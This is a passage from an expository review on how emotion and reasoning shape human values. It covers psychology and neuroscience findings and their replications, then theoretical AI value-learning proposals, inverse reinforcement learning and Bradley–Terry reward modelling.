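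Beliefs also change valence. People enjoy a wine more when they expect it to be good, and jumping out of a plane can be terrifying or thrilling depending on whether the jumper trusts the parachute. So even if people choose by feeling, reasoning can influence the choice by changing the feeling. Most of the evidence Carruthers cites is about intuitive decisions. He and some other researchers think valence underlies deliberate decisions too, but that is more controversial.

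*What Makes Emotions Positive or Negative?* (2026) goes further and rejects valence for classifying emotions because it predicts too little and hampers research. On this view, the important features of an emotion are how the person has appraised the situation, what the emotion inclines them to do, and how it works between people. For example, fear and anger are both unpleasant, but Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found in 2001 that fearful people estimated risks pessimistically while angry people estimated them optimistically, much as happy people did.

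The paper still gives valence a smaller role, in how people feel about their own feelings. A mourner at a funeral may feel that her grief is right and be troubled if she feels cheerful. The paper suggests that this comparison between how people feel and how they want to feel predicts which feelings they try to change.

These positions are more compatible than they look. Valence could be the scale on which people compare a concert with an early night, even if it is a poor predictor of what an angry person will do next. The criticism still counts against describing someone's emotional priorities with a single number from good to bad.

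### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found that the brain handles wanting and enjoying separately, though people usually assume that they want things because they enjoy them. In 1989 he and his colleagues destroyed most of the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved if they hadn't been fed by tube. But when the researchers put sugar water in the rats' mouths, the rats licked their lips as healthy rats do, which Berridge treats as a sign of liking. Mice with unusually high dopamine worked harder for sweet food but showed no more signs of enjoying it.

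In a 2013 experiment, Berridge and Mike Robinson taught rats that a lever signalled a squirt of intensely salty water, and the rats learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to induce a state of salt shortage in the rats. When the lever next appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it. They had never enjoyed the salt, so they could not have learned to want it from liking it.

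Berridge and Terry Robinson explain addiction as the result of repeated drug use making the wanting system more sensitive, so a familiar street corner can trigger a strong urge to take the drug even if it no longer gives much pleasure. This fits Frankfurt's unwilling addict well, and perhaps Ines with her clips. The evidence from people is less direct than that from rodents because it relies on self-reports and on milder changes to brain chemistry.

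"Wanting" in Berridge's sense is a pull that cues trigger, unlike an ordinary plan such as wanting to finish a degree. So a person can be drawn to one thing, enjoy another, and have decided to pursue a third. If valence means pleasantness, it can't be the only thing that determines what people pursue. Someone who claims that feeling sets our ends has to say whether they mean the pull or the pleasure.

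### Damasio's patients and the Iowa gambling task

The neurologist Antonio Damasio had a patient he called Elliot, who lost tissue near the front of his brain when surgeons removed a tumour. Elliot's intelligence was intact. He could list several ways to handle a social problem and foresee the consequences, but he said he still wouldn't know what to do. He lost jobs, and his business failed. Damasio noticed that Elliot described all this without distress, and suspected that Elliot reasoned badly because he felt too little.

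Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis explains how that could happen. When an action turns out badly, the body reacts, and the brain links the reaction to that kind of action. Later, the thought of the action brings back the reaction, or a trace of it in the brain, and steers the person away before they have worked through the drawbacks. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain, makes the link. Elliot's injury damaged this area.

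Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues tested the idea with a card game called the Iowa gambling task. Players take 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but include losses of $1,250 in every ten cards, for a net loss of $250. The other two pay $50 a card and include losses of $250 in every ten, for a net gain of $250. In a 1997 study of ten healthy people and six patients, the healthy players started to avoid the losing decks, and to sweat slightly before reaching for one, before they could say what was wrong with those decks. The patients never showed this sweating response. Three of them worked out which decks were bad but still chose badly.

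Critics have challenged almost every step from this result to the hypothesis:

- Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) questioned players in more detail and found that those who chose well could usually say which decks were better. The original questions may have missed what players already knew.
- Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) pointed out that the bad decks start with a run of wins, so players have to unlearn an early preference. When they reordered the cards to bring the losses forward, patients with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy players.
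- Nigel North and Ronan O'Carroll (2001) found that people with spinal injuries, who get much less feedback from the body, played normally. Damasio can answer that the brain is able to simulate the bodily state, but this makes the hypothesis much harder to test.

Cases like Elliot's are still good evidence that people can know a great deal about their options and fail to choose sensibly among them. But they don't establish that a lack of bodily warnings causes this failure. They are also weaker evidence about people's goals than they seem, because everyone who plays the card game already wants to win.

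The same goes for the rats without dopamine, which lost the drive to seek food. Together, these studies strongly support the claim that people need affective systems to pursue what matters to them. They don't show that every end comes from feeling, or that reasoning could never lead someone to a new one. That stronger claim still depends on Hume's argument.

### Can a bad smell make people more moralistic?

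Disgust is unusually well suited to testing whether feeling causes particular judgements, because a smell can disgust people without making them think that someone has done something wrong. Anger usually involves that thought, so an angry person has already partly made the judgement. If a foul smell made people condemn shoplifting more harshly, the feeling alone would be responsible.

Early results suggested that feeling does drive reasoning about values. In 2005 Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust at an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". Participants then judged actions more harshly when the description contained their word. Other researchers used fart spray, a filthy desk or a disgusting film scene and also reported harsher judgements, though sometimes only among people who pay close attention to their bodily sensations.

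Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 experiments on this question, including unpublished ones. On average, the judgements of the disgusted and comparison groups differed by 0.11 standard deviations (*d* = 0.11), where 0.2 is conventionally considered small. The effect averaged 0.17 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, which suggests that researchers and journals had favoured positive results. When Landy and Goodwin corrected the published studies for this, the effect fell to −0.01.

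Tastes and smells had seemed the most promising way to produce the effect. Kendall Eskine and colleagues found in a 2011 experiment with 57 people that a bitter drink made moral judgements much harsher than water did (*d* = 1.09). Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,137 participants in 11 studies, reported in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*. Each person drank Swedish Bitters, water or fruit punch and rated the wrongness of six acts, such as a politician taking bribes, from 0 to 100.

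| Drink | How disgusting it was (1–7) | Average wrongness (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish Bitters | 5.84 | 70.65 |
| Water | 1.36 | 68.94 |
| Fruit punch | 1.95 | 71.29 |

The bitter drink clearly disgusted people, so the studies didn't fail for lack of disgust. One analysis found slightly harsher judgements after bitters than after water, but people who drank the punch were just as harsh as those who drank bitters. The original study had also found a stronger effect among conservatives, but the replication found no reliable effect in either political group.

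A newer review, *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025), offers evidence for the opposite view. It combined 101 studies and reported an effect of 0.40, but 49 of those only measured whether disgust and harsh judgement go together. In the studies of temporary disgust, the effect was 0.30. Salvo and colleagues found little sign of publication bias, but they included only peer-reviewed articles, and their list omits the replication by Ghelfi and colleagues. Results also varied across the studies far more than chance would explain. The replication deserves more weight on this question because the laboratories registered their plans in advance and the combined result includes their data whether or not they found an effect.

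People who are easily disgusted tend to judge moral violations more harshly. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, found a correlation of .23 across 72,443 people. This doesn't show which causes which. As Landy and Goodwin point out, strict people may notice more dog mess because they are watching for it, and conservatives tend to score higher on both measures. Moral violations may also cause disgust. Salvo and colleagues put that effect at 0.55 across 78 studies, although people sometimes say "disgusting" when they mean they are angry.

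### Feelings about the act itself

The disgust studies do not rule out a more plausible version of the claim, because a stray smell is a poor substitute for the horror a person feels at the thought of killing someone. Joshua Greene and colleagues tested something closer to this version in 2001 by scanning people's brains as they considered dilemmas. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a switch that sends it towards one person. In another, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people accept pulling the switch but reject pushing the man.

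Dilemmas such as whether to push one person to their death to save several others produced more activity in brain areas linked with emotion. Greene proposed that a fast emotional response against pushing competes with slower reasoning that favours saving the greater number. Part of his evidence was that people who approved of the "personal" harms took longer to answer.

The response-time evidence didn't hold up when Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed it in 2009. They found that the difference came from a few dilemmas in which almost nobody approved of the harm. In a 2008 experiment by Greene and colleagues, a distracting task slowed people's choices to save the greater number but didn't make those choices less common. Gustav Tinghög and colleagues (2016) tested more than 1,400 people in three countries and found that neither time pressure nor distraction changed their moral judgements.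 In 2019, Bence Bago and Wim De Neys asked people for a rushed answer and then a considered one. Most of those who favoured saving the greater number in their considered answer had also favoured it in their rushed one, so they hadn't needed to overrule a first reaction by reasoning.

The difference between the dilemmas is robust. In 2022, Bago and a large group of collaborators tested 27,502 people in 45 countries and again found that people consider the sacrifice less acceptable when it involves using physical force on the victim. But people might object to pushing for a reason, for example because it uses the man as a tool, and the result alone isn't enough to determine whether their judgment comes from such a reason or from a feeling.

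Brain damage provides more direct evidence. Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2007) found that six patients with ventromedial damage were more willing than other people to approve of harming one person to save several in the most emotional dilemmas. They answered less emotional questions normally. An emotional response seems to have been holding the other people back. But the sample was small, and the damage doesn't remove all emotion. Patients with it are also more likely than others to reject unfair offers of money, which looks more like anger than calculation.

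Other work suggests that beliefs often matter more than the strength of a feeling. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, draw on an earlier finding that the harm people expected from incest predicted whether they condemned it, but their sensitivity to disgust didn't. Landy and Goodwin describe a similar study in which people had to choose between committing incest and letting someone be seriously harmed. Their judgements depended more on which choice they thought would do less harm than on whether they felt more disgust or more sympathy. There is therefore moderate evidence that feelings about an act help cause judgements of it, but only weak evidence that unrelated feelings do.

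### Do people judge first and reason afterwards?

Haidt's social intuitionist model (2001) is the best-known statement of the idea that reasoning comes after judgement. A person hears about an act, has a quick and often emotional intuition that it is wrong, and judges it at once. If asked for reasons, the person looks for ones that support the judgement, as a lawyer does for a client. Reasoning still has a role in the model, because people can influence each other's intuitions by talking. Haidt also allowed that someone can reason their way to a judgement alone, though he thought this was rare.

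His most famous evidence comes from a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once while on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy read the story to about 30 students in an unpublished study from 2000, and an interviewer challenged whatever reasons the students gave. At first 20% said the act was OK, and by the end 32% did. Many of the rest gave up their reasons but kept their judgement, which Haidt called moral dumbfounding.

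Royzman and colleagues suspected that students still had reasons but had stopped giving them. Nobody is harmed in the story, but readers may not believe that. When 24 students rated how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100, they gave 83 to the siblings keeping the secret, but only 25 to their relationship being unharmed and 20 to the absence of bad consequences.

Next the researchers interviewed 28 students, roughly as Haidt had. Of these, 21 said the act was not OK. None changed their mind after the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur, but 17 dropped at least one reason, and 15 said at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. By Haidt's standards they were dumbfounded. But all 21 then said they couldn't believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had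 felt under pressure or had thought they were supposed to assume there was no harm.

In a third study, 53 students completed surveys over several weeks about their judgement of the story, their beliefs about harm and their views on when an act can be wrong. Only 14 had no reason to disapprove of the act, and 3 of those disapproved anyway. Royzman and colleagues put the true rate of dumbfounding at about zero.

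Their samples are small, and they counted people's disbelief that an act was harmless as a reason for their judgement without showing that it had produced the judgement. Someone could feel revulsion first and expect harm because of it. The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* describe a further experiment by Haidt and Björklund in which a distracting task made students more dumbfounded but left their judgements unchanged. We'd expect this if giving reasons takes effort and judging doesn't, but also if people had good reasons and found them hard to put into words while distracted.

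How well people can justify a moral judgment may also depend on what they are asked to justify. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were less often at a loss explaining what a harmless but offensive act showed about someone's character than explaining why the act was wrong. Some of the people who seem dumbfounded may have been judging the person rather than the act.

There is better evidence that people can invent reasons after the fact. In 2012 Lars Hall and colleagues had 160 people rate moral statements on a form that secretly reversed the meaning of two of them. When the researchers asked participants to explain their ratings, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier. Those who did so weren't reporting the reasons behind their original answer. They may still have had reasons for that answer, and the experiment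 doesn't show that feeling produced it.

### When argument changes what people do

If reasoning only defended judgements people had already made, a good argument would rarely change anyone's behaviour. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested this in a 2020 study at the University of California, Riverside. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article and discussed the topic in a small group for 50 minutes, and could also watch a related video.

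Afterwards, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that it is unethical to eat meat from factory farms, compared with 29% of the others. The researchers obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants, covering 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Even if students gave the questionnaire answers they thought their teachers wanted, that wouldn't explain why the meat group bought meat less often.

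The result could have come from the video rather than the argument. In a follow-up published in 2023, all 730 students read and discussed a philosophical argument for vegetarianism, but only half watched a film with factory-farm footage. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, with no difference between those who saw the film and those who didn't. Among students whose receipts the researchers could obtain, meat fell from 30% to 23% of total purchases, while it didn't change in a comparison group. The drop may have been larger among those who saw the film.

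None of this requires reasoning without feeling. The argument depends on the premise that it is wrong to cause pain without a good reason, and would probably not move a student who didn't care about pain. It may have worked by getting students to feel for pigs what they already felt for dogs. Haidt could add that, in his model, people can change each other's intuitions through discussion. Schwitzgebel and colleagues say they don't know which part of the teaching had the effect.

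Reasoning can also change judgements when nobody is arguing for a conclusion. Karen Huang, Greene and Max Bazerman (2019) asked people whether a hospital should take oxygen from one patient to save nine others. Participants who first considered what they would want if they had an equal chance of being any of the ten were more likely to approve of saving the nine. The effect appeared in several dilemmas across seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. The researchers prompted this reasoning, so the experiments don't show how often people reason this way unprompted.

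People also reach conclusions they don't act on. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) surveyed American professors and found that 60% of ethicists thought regularly eating the meat of mammals was bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But the ethicists were not clearly less likely to have eaten it at their last evening meal. Hume would have expected this gap between judging and wanting, though the students' lunches show that it isn't always there.

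Reasoning sometimes comes after the judgement, and people can be bad at telling when it has. The claim that it usually does has less support than either of those claims, because the best-known evidence has an ordinary explanation and arguments demonstrably change some people's views and behaviour. But no one has measured how people reach a representative sample of their everyday value judgements, so the proportion is unknown.

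## Can a model of human values be built on a theory of emotion?

Some AI safety researchers have proposed that a machine should learn what people value from how the brain produces feelings and rewards. Their proposals require feelings to carry enough information about what matters to a person, in a form that a machine could learn, but don't depend on the stronger claim that people reason only to justify what they already feel. The proposals are theoretical, and several appeared as posts on LessWrong, an online forum where researchers discuss early ideas.

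### Concepts that carry a feeling

A ranking of options can misrepresent even simple wants. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a task in which children point at one of two trays, one with five treats and one with two, and get the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. A model that infers preferences from choices would rank two treats above five for these children.

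Like Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Sotala objects that a ranking leaves out people's reasons, which matter when the world changes. American law once held that landowners controlled the air above their land without limit. After the invention of the airplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. A machine given only the landowners' preference for unlimited ownership couldn't have inferred that they would lose little by giving up the airways.

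Sotala takes his alternative from reinforcement learning, which distinguishes reward from value. Reward is what a system gets now, while the value of a situation is the reward it can expect to get from there. Suppose a snake at the zoo frightens a boy, giving him a reward of −10, and the number shrinks by a tenth for each earlier step that led to the snake. Being at the zoo then has a value of −9, and accepting an invitation to go has a value of −8.1. Sotala points out that real fears spread in much the same way, from snakes to zoos to invitations.

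He suggests that the brain groups situations that have led to reward under a single concept and then attaches a good or bad feeling to that concept. He defines human values as such concepts that people have come to care about for their own sake. For example, a woman may take up running to see her friends and still love it after they have moved away. If she lost interest when they left, running was only an instrumental value.

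A machine built on this definition would first learn what a particular person finds rewarding, including food, relief from pain, a sense of competence and the approval that comes with some moral intuitions. It would then map the person's concepts and the feeling attached to each, and use the map to rank outcomes. For an unfamiliar future, it would estimate how rewarding the person would find living in it, and use that to predict what they would come to value there. If the map contained a contradiction, it would predict which side would feel right to the person after they had thought about both.

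That last prediction may have no single correct answer, because people's conclusions can depend on which dilemma they consider first. Sotala suggests that the machine could then nudge someone towards the values that are easiest to satisfy, if their present values allow it. The model would then be hard to check, because the machine could make its predictions come true by changing the person.

Sotala acknowledges gaps in his framework. It can represent an addict's wish to quit as a bad feeling about being a drug user, but it doesn't fully explain why the addict takes the drug anyway. It also wouldn't have predicted that less emotional people are more willing to harm one person to save several.

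### Starting from what mammals share

In *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016), Sarma and Hay ask what a machine should assume about human values before it has observed anyone. They divide these values into the emotional drives people share with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural change. They would give the machine the mammalian drives as a rough starting guess and let it learn the rest by watching people, for example through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. For the drives, they use seven systems described by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven.

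| System | What it does in mammals |
|---|---|
| SEEKING | Drives exploration, such as the search for food or shelter |
| RAGE | Directs aggression at a particular threat |
| FEAR | Creates a state the animal wants to escape, often freezing first and fleeing later |
| LUST | Drives courtship and reproduction |
| CARE | Produces tenderness towards offspring and other loved ones |
| PANIC/GRIEF | Makes separation painful, which pushes animals towards company |
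| PLAY | Builds friendships and teaches skills through mock fights |

Sarma and Hay imagine a household robot that realises the family dog is nutritious but not that the family loves it. A robot that already expected people to form tender attachments would need less evidence to avoid this mistake.

Some invented numbers show how much less. Suppose the robot must be 99% sure that the dog is a companion before it plans any meals, and each friendly act is three times as likely if the dog is a companion as if it is food. A robot that starts at 50% needs to see five such acts, one that starts at 95% needs two, and one that starts at 5% needs seven. So a starting guess from neuroscience saves examples only if the neuroscience is right.

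Even a correct guess of this kind would reveal little about individuals. If everyone has all seven systems, the list can't explain why one person puts security first and another puts adventure first. CARE closely resembles Schwartz's benevolence, and SEEKING partly resembles stimulation, but tradition has no obvious counterpart. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) offers another breakdown that includes specifically human versions of the shared drives, such as gift giving and storytelling. This covers more of human life but also leaves the machine more to learn from people.

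Sarma and Hay did suggest a test of their idea. Once the technology allowed it, researchers could have a machine infer goals from videos of people and, separately, from videos of other mammals, and compare the results.

### From many signals to one ranking

In *Values, Valence, and Alignment* (2019), Gordon Worley describes the brain as a collection of control systems. Each acts to keep something near a target, as a thermostat does, and signals how things are going with good or bad valence. Worley thinks the brain constructs value out of valence, whereas Carruthers holds that valence represents value.

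Let x be a possible state of the world and H(x) that state as a person perceives it. Each control system responds to H(x) with a number υ, its valence. A function α then combines these numbers into one:

π(x) = α(υ₁(H(x)), υ₂(H(x)), …)

The person prefers whichever state has the higher π. Suppose only two systems matter on a winter evening, one for warmth and one for company. Staying in scores +3 for warmth and −2 for company, and going out scores −1 and +4. If α adds the scores, going out wins by 3 to 1. If α counts warmth double, staying in wins by 4 to 2. The ranking therefore depends on α as well as on the feelings, and Worley doesn't say what α is.

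He then defines alignment. An AI system with utility function U is aligned with the person if, for every pair of states x and y:

π(x) ≥ π(y) if and only if U(x) ≥ U(y)

This condition covers only the order of the states, which isn't enough when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose three states score 0, 1 and 10 on π, and 0, 9 and 10 on the machine's U, so the order is the same. Given a choice between the middle state for certain and a coin toss between the other two, a person who picks the higher average π will take the coin toss (5 against 1), while a machine that picks the higher average U will take the middle state (9 against 5).

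Worley presents the model as a work in progress and as a bet on future neuroscience. He notes that it ranks every possible state of the world, which no finite brain could do, and that it describes a person's values only at a single moment.

A commenter on the post raised the more basic problem that most people don't want a drug that would maximise some signal in their brains, and that their refusal is a genuine preference. The commenter argued that valence trains people's preferences but isn't what those preferences aim at, so researchers would still have to study behaviour to find out which preferences people ended up with. The reply was that observing neurons in detail requires weaker assumptions than watching people from the outside. Worley could also measure how people feel when they imagine taking heroin, and most feel bad. But his formula uses the valence their brains would generate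 if they took it, which could be very good.

### Valence as a property of thoughts

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes avoids this ambiguity by attaching valence to thoughts. His work, including *Valence & Normativity* (2023), describes valence as a signal that determines whether the current thought stays in mind. If someone thinks of opening the window and the signal is positive, the thought persists and they may get up. If it is negative, the brain replaces the thought with another. Byrnes distinguishes valence from pleasure. A cold person will climb the stairs to fetch a sweater without enjoying the climb, because the thought of getting warm is enough to motivate them.

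One activity can therefore have several valences. Going to the gym is attractive as a way of keeping a resolution and unattractive as an hour somewhere cold and loud. Byrnes thinks all valence originates in innate drives, such as the drives to avoid pain and to be liked, and spreads to other concepts through learning. He also thinks all desires and norms are made of valence, as bacteria are made of atoms, so understanding valence is necessary for explaining them but leaves most of the explanation still to be worked out.

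Byrnes uses a deliberately modest definition of "values", which is whatever people say their values are when asked. When a smoker announces that she'll quit, she is thinking mostly about the announcement and how it will sound, and hardly at all about tomorrow's craving. She may be completely sincere and still smoke tomorrow. A machine based on this account would need to predict what she'll say about smoking and, separately, what she'll think about when someone offers her a cigarette.

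Byrnes also proposes that the valence of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the valences of its parts. If so, a machine could learn how someone feels about individual concepts and work out how they feel about combinations of them. But a football fan who hates a rival club may love the thought of beating it. Byrnes's answer to such cases, rewritten in June 2026, is that the rule applies to the brain's learned guess about a thought's valence, which innate drives can override. He says he may not have sorted out all the details.

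### Reward as evidence

People sometimes discover they were wrong about what they wanted. A man might train for years as a lawyer and then realise that he was only doing what his family expected. In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell treat these as real discoveries. They think people have beliefs about their own values, and that reward signals in the brain are evidence for those beliefs but are not themselves the values.

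In their example, a person tastes escamoles, a Mexican dish, enjoys it, and concludes that it's good. Then she learns that she has been eating ant larvae, and her disgust lowers her opinion. Later she reflects that any insect in her mouth would disgust her, so the feeling is weak evidence of what she values. Statisticians call this reasoning "explaining away", and it partly restores her opinion of the dish.

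Suppose she begins 50% sure that she values avoiding the dish. She expects to feel disgust 90% of the time if she does value avoiding it, and 10% of the time if she doesn't. Feeling disgusted should then raise her confidence to 90%. But if insects would disgust her 90% of the time whether or not she values avoiding the dish, the feeling is no evidence, and she should stay at 50%.

A machine built on this idea would infer the values that best account for a person's rewards, after allowing for other causes such as reflexes and drugs. Its model of someone's values might become more accurate than their own. This requires that there be real values to discover, which Wentworth and Lorell address in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*. Harry Potter is fictional, yet readers can discover things about him and be mistaken about him, because a single consistent character accounts for what thousands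 of pages depict. A person's values are real in the same sense if a consistent set of values gives a compact account of their rewards. Wentworth and Lorell accept that human rewards might not fit any such pattern, in which case they say a sceptic who denied that there was anything to discover would be right.

They use the same idea to distinguish a change in someone's values from a change in their beliefs. Having a baby can alter a woman's rewards for years, so it makes sense to say her values have changed. A manager who finds that he is too squeamish to treat his colleagues ruthlessly has probably learned something about himself that was already true.

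One commenter asked what would happen if someone lost all her reward signals and received a device for programming new ones. She would probably use her beliefs about what she valued to restore the old ones, which suggests that values can outlast the rewards that are supposed to reveal them. The reply was that her beliefs are like a temporary copy used to rebuild a wiped database. The database is still the normal source of truth, even if the copy had to stand in for it once. That seems right if she loses her rewards briefly, but it is less convincing if she lives for decades on rewards she wrote herself.

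### Enjoying something you reject

Imagine that Lena enjoys spreading unkind gossip about her colleagues. She has thought about it, considers it cruel, and wishes she didn't enjoy it.

Sotala's machine would record that Lena feels good about gossip and bad about cruelty, and predict which feeling would prevail if she thought it through. Worley's formula has no separate step for reflection, so Lena's disapproval is only one more signal. If her enjoyment is stronger, an aligned machine will rank an evening of gossip above an evening without it.

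Byrnes would count kindness and not gossiping among Lena's values, because she would name them if asked. He would still expect her to gossip whenever a good story distracts her from the thought of her own cruelty. Sarma and Hay's machine would start with the assumption that she wants company, and would have to learn about both the gossip and the shame from observation. Sarma and Hay don't say what it should do when an inherited drive conflicts with a cultural rule.

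Wentworth and Lorell allow that Lena may be wrong about herself. If she enjoys gossip only because it makes her feel included, she may not value it at all. But her disapproval could be left over from a strict upbringing. In that case, the machine might conclude that she values gossip more than she thinks, and Lena could reasonably ask what evidence supports that conclusion.

Suppose Lena then makes close friends and gossip loses its appeal. Sotala would call it an instrumental value that has lost its source of reward. Wentworth and Lorell could say she never valued it, while Worley would just give it a lower score. All three can describe what happened, so the case doesn't help us choose between them. It would help if one had predicted the change.

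### Does the brain have a circuit for grief?

Sarma and Hay's starting guess depends on the disputed claim that all mammals have much the same emotional systems. Panksepp relied heavily on animal experiments. Electrical stimulation deep in the brain can make an animal attack, flee or call out as if it had lost its mother, and animals will work to switch some of these currents on and others off. Young rats still play after researchers remove their cortex, the outer layer of the brain. Panksepp concluded that these deep circuits produce feelings as well as behaviour, and that people inherited them.

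The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that emotions such as fear are categories that people construct. On her view, the brain uses concepts learned from experience to interpret what is happening in the body, so the same pounding heart may become fear before an exam and excitement before a race. A frightened animal may freeze, run or fight. Barrett accepts that there are circuits for these behaviours, but not that a circuit for freezing is a circuit for fear. As Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) report in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, she also doubts how far the animal studies generalise and how reliable their methods are.

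In 2012 Kristen Lindquist, Barrett and colleagues reviewed brain-scanning studies and found little evidence that particular emotions belong to particular regions. This counts against simple maps of emotion, but scans are too coarse to rule out small circuits deep in the brain. Panksepp's experiments are stronger evidence than scans about what causes emotional behaviour, but weaker evidence about what people feel, because rats can't report their feelings.

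If Barrett is right, a machine has to learn both what triggers grief and the concepts of grief that a person's language and culture have taught them, so it would need more examples than if grief were the same for everyone. It could still start from simpler facts, such as that injuries hurt and babies need care. Worley's model would be less affected, because it needs only valence, which Barrett also treats as a basic feature of experience. Sotala's account doesn't depend on a fixed list of emotions either.

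### Which signal to read

A machine that learned values from the brain would also have to distinguish wanting from liking, since people can be drawn to things they don't enjoy. As a preliminary conjecture, Sotala bases values on liking, because wanting without liking seems closer to compulsion than to anything people care about. But one of his examples, the salt-starved rats, is better evidence about wanting than about liking.

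Byrnes's valence is closer to motivation than to pleasure, and Wentworth and Lorell describe reward only loosely. So two machines could each correctly apply one of these theories to Ines's brain and get different answers about whether she values her late-night clips.

An experiment could settle such disagreements if the theories made different numerical predictions, but so far they don't. Sotala says his framework isn't yet specific enough to predict anything new. Byrnes regards it as almost a tautology that people do something only when the thought of doing it has positive valence, so no action could count against that claim. But neuroscientists could find that he is wrong to claim that valence is a real signal carried by identifiable neurons.

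Wentworth and Lorell predict that people who learn that a feeling has an irrelevant cause will give it less weight. Landy and Goodwin's finding that unrelated disgust barely affects moral judgements fits this prediction, but it fits equally well with the view that disgust of any kind has little influence on moral judgements. A better test would be to ask people how they feel about a range of outcomes and fit α to half of their choices. Researchers could then check whether a model that includes the feelings predicts the other half better than a model that has only the choices.

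### Checking the psychology first

Sarma, Hay and Safron argued that researchers should thoroughly check the psychology of human values before AI designers rely on it. They proposed that experts nominate "linchpin" findings, which many other claims depend on, and debate them until they agree on which to retest. For broad disputes that no single experiment could resolve, such as the one about emotion, they suggested workshops and special issues of journals. By late 2018 they had set up a project on the Open Science Framework, a website for sharing research plans and data, and were collecting suggestions for studies to repeat.

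Other psychologists have independently tested some of the relevant findings. Sotala bases his account of moral judgement on Haidt's model and illustrates it with the story of Julie and Mark, which Royzman and colleagues had already called into question. Their criticism doesn't refute Sotala, because he allows for private reasoning. But since the replication by Ghelfi and colleagues, a machine that treated every flash of disgust as a value would be relying on some of the weakest evidence in the field.

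A December 2025 proposal by Roger Dearnaley, listed on LessWrong's *Human Values* page, would ground value learning in evolutionary psychology instead of particular emotions. He would define human values as the moral intuitions that the great majority of people share because of common inherited tendencies. This is safer than guessing, but it usually doesn't settle the many questions people disagree about, such as how to balance individual freedom against social cohesion.

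Edelman and colleagues, also writing in December 2025, complain that preference models struggle to tell values from other signals. Models based on feeling have the same problem, since a drug rush and the pleasure of seeing an old friend can both register as reward. Developers may also not need a theory of emotion. Most people learn fairly well what their friends care about by listening to them and watching what they do, though they couldn't define a value or name a brain circuit.

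## Can values be inferred from what people choose?

A machine can also try to learn what people care about by watching what they do. The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised this in 2000. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give machines a reward function that would let them act well. A reward function is often much shorter than a list of actions. For example, "Get to work quickly and avoid tolls" covers thousands of turns, including turns at junctions the driver has never seen.

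Suppose a program is learning what drivers care about from the routes they choose. It first guesses how much they mind each minute of driving and each toll. It then works out how drivers with those preferences would behave and compares the result with what real drivers did. If the simulated drivers pay a toll on 30% of trips and the real ones on only 10%, the program makes tolls count more heavily against a route and tries again. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) reviews a common version of this method, in which the program stops when averages like these match.

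The program also needs an assumption about how people choose. Real drivers miss exits, so it can't assume that they always take the best route. The usual assumption is that people choose better options more often:

P(a) ∝ exp(β · value(a))

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and "value" means expected reward, as in Sotala's zoo example. The number β measures how reliably the person takes the better option. If two routes differ in value by 1, a driver takes the better one 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3.

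A driver with a β of 1 would also take the better route 95% of the time if she valued it 3 units more than the other. Her choices alone can't show whether she cares a lot about the difference or just chooses carefully. They also depend on what she believes, since she may take a slower road because she has never heard of the faster one.

### From comparisons to reward scores

Developers use the same assumption to turn raters' comparisons into reward scores. With two options, A and B, and β set to 1, the formula becomes

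P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where r is the reward score. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

This is the Bradley–Terry rule, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The sigmoid function σ converts any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

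To fit the scores, the developer gives the reward model a penalty for each comparison. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the penalty as log(1 + exp(−(r(picked) − r(rejected)))). If the picked reply scores 2 higher than the rejected one, the penalty is 0.13. If it scores 2 lower, the penalty is 2.13. When raters pick the warmer of two replies in 70 comparisons out of 100, the total penalty is smallest if the warmer reply scores higher by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, which is the gap at which the rule predicts 70%.

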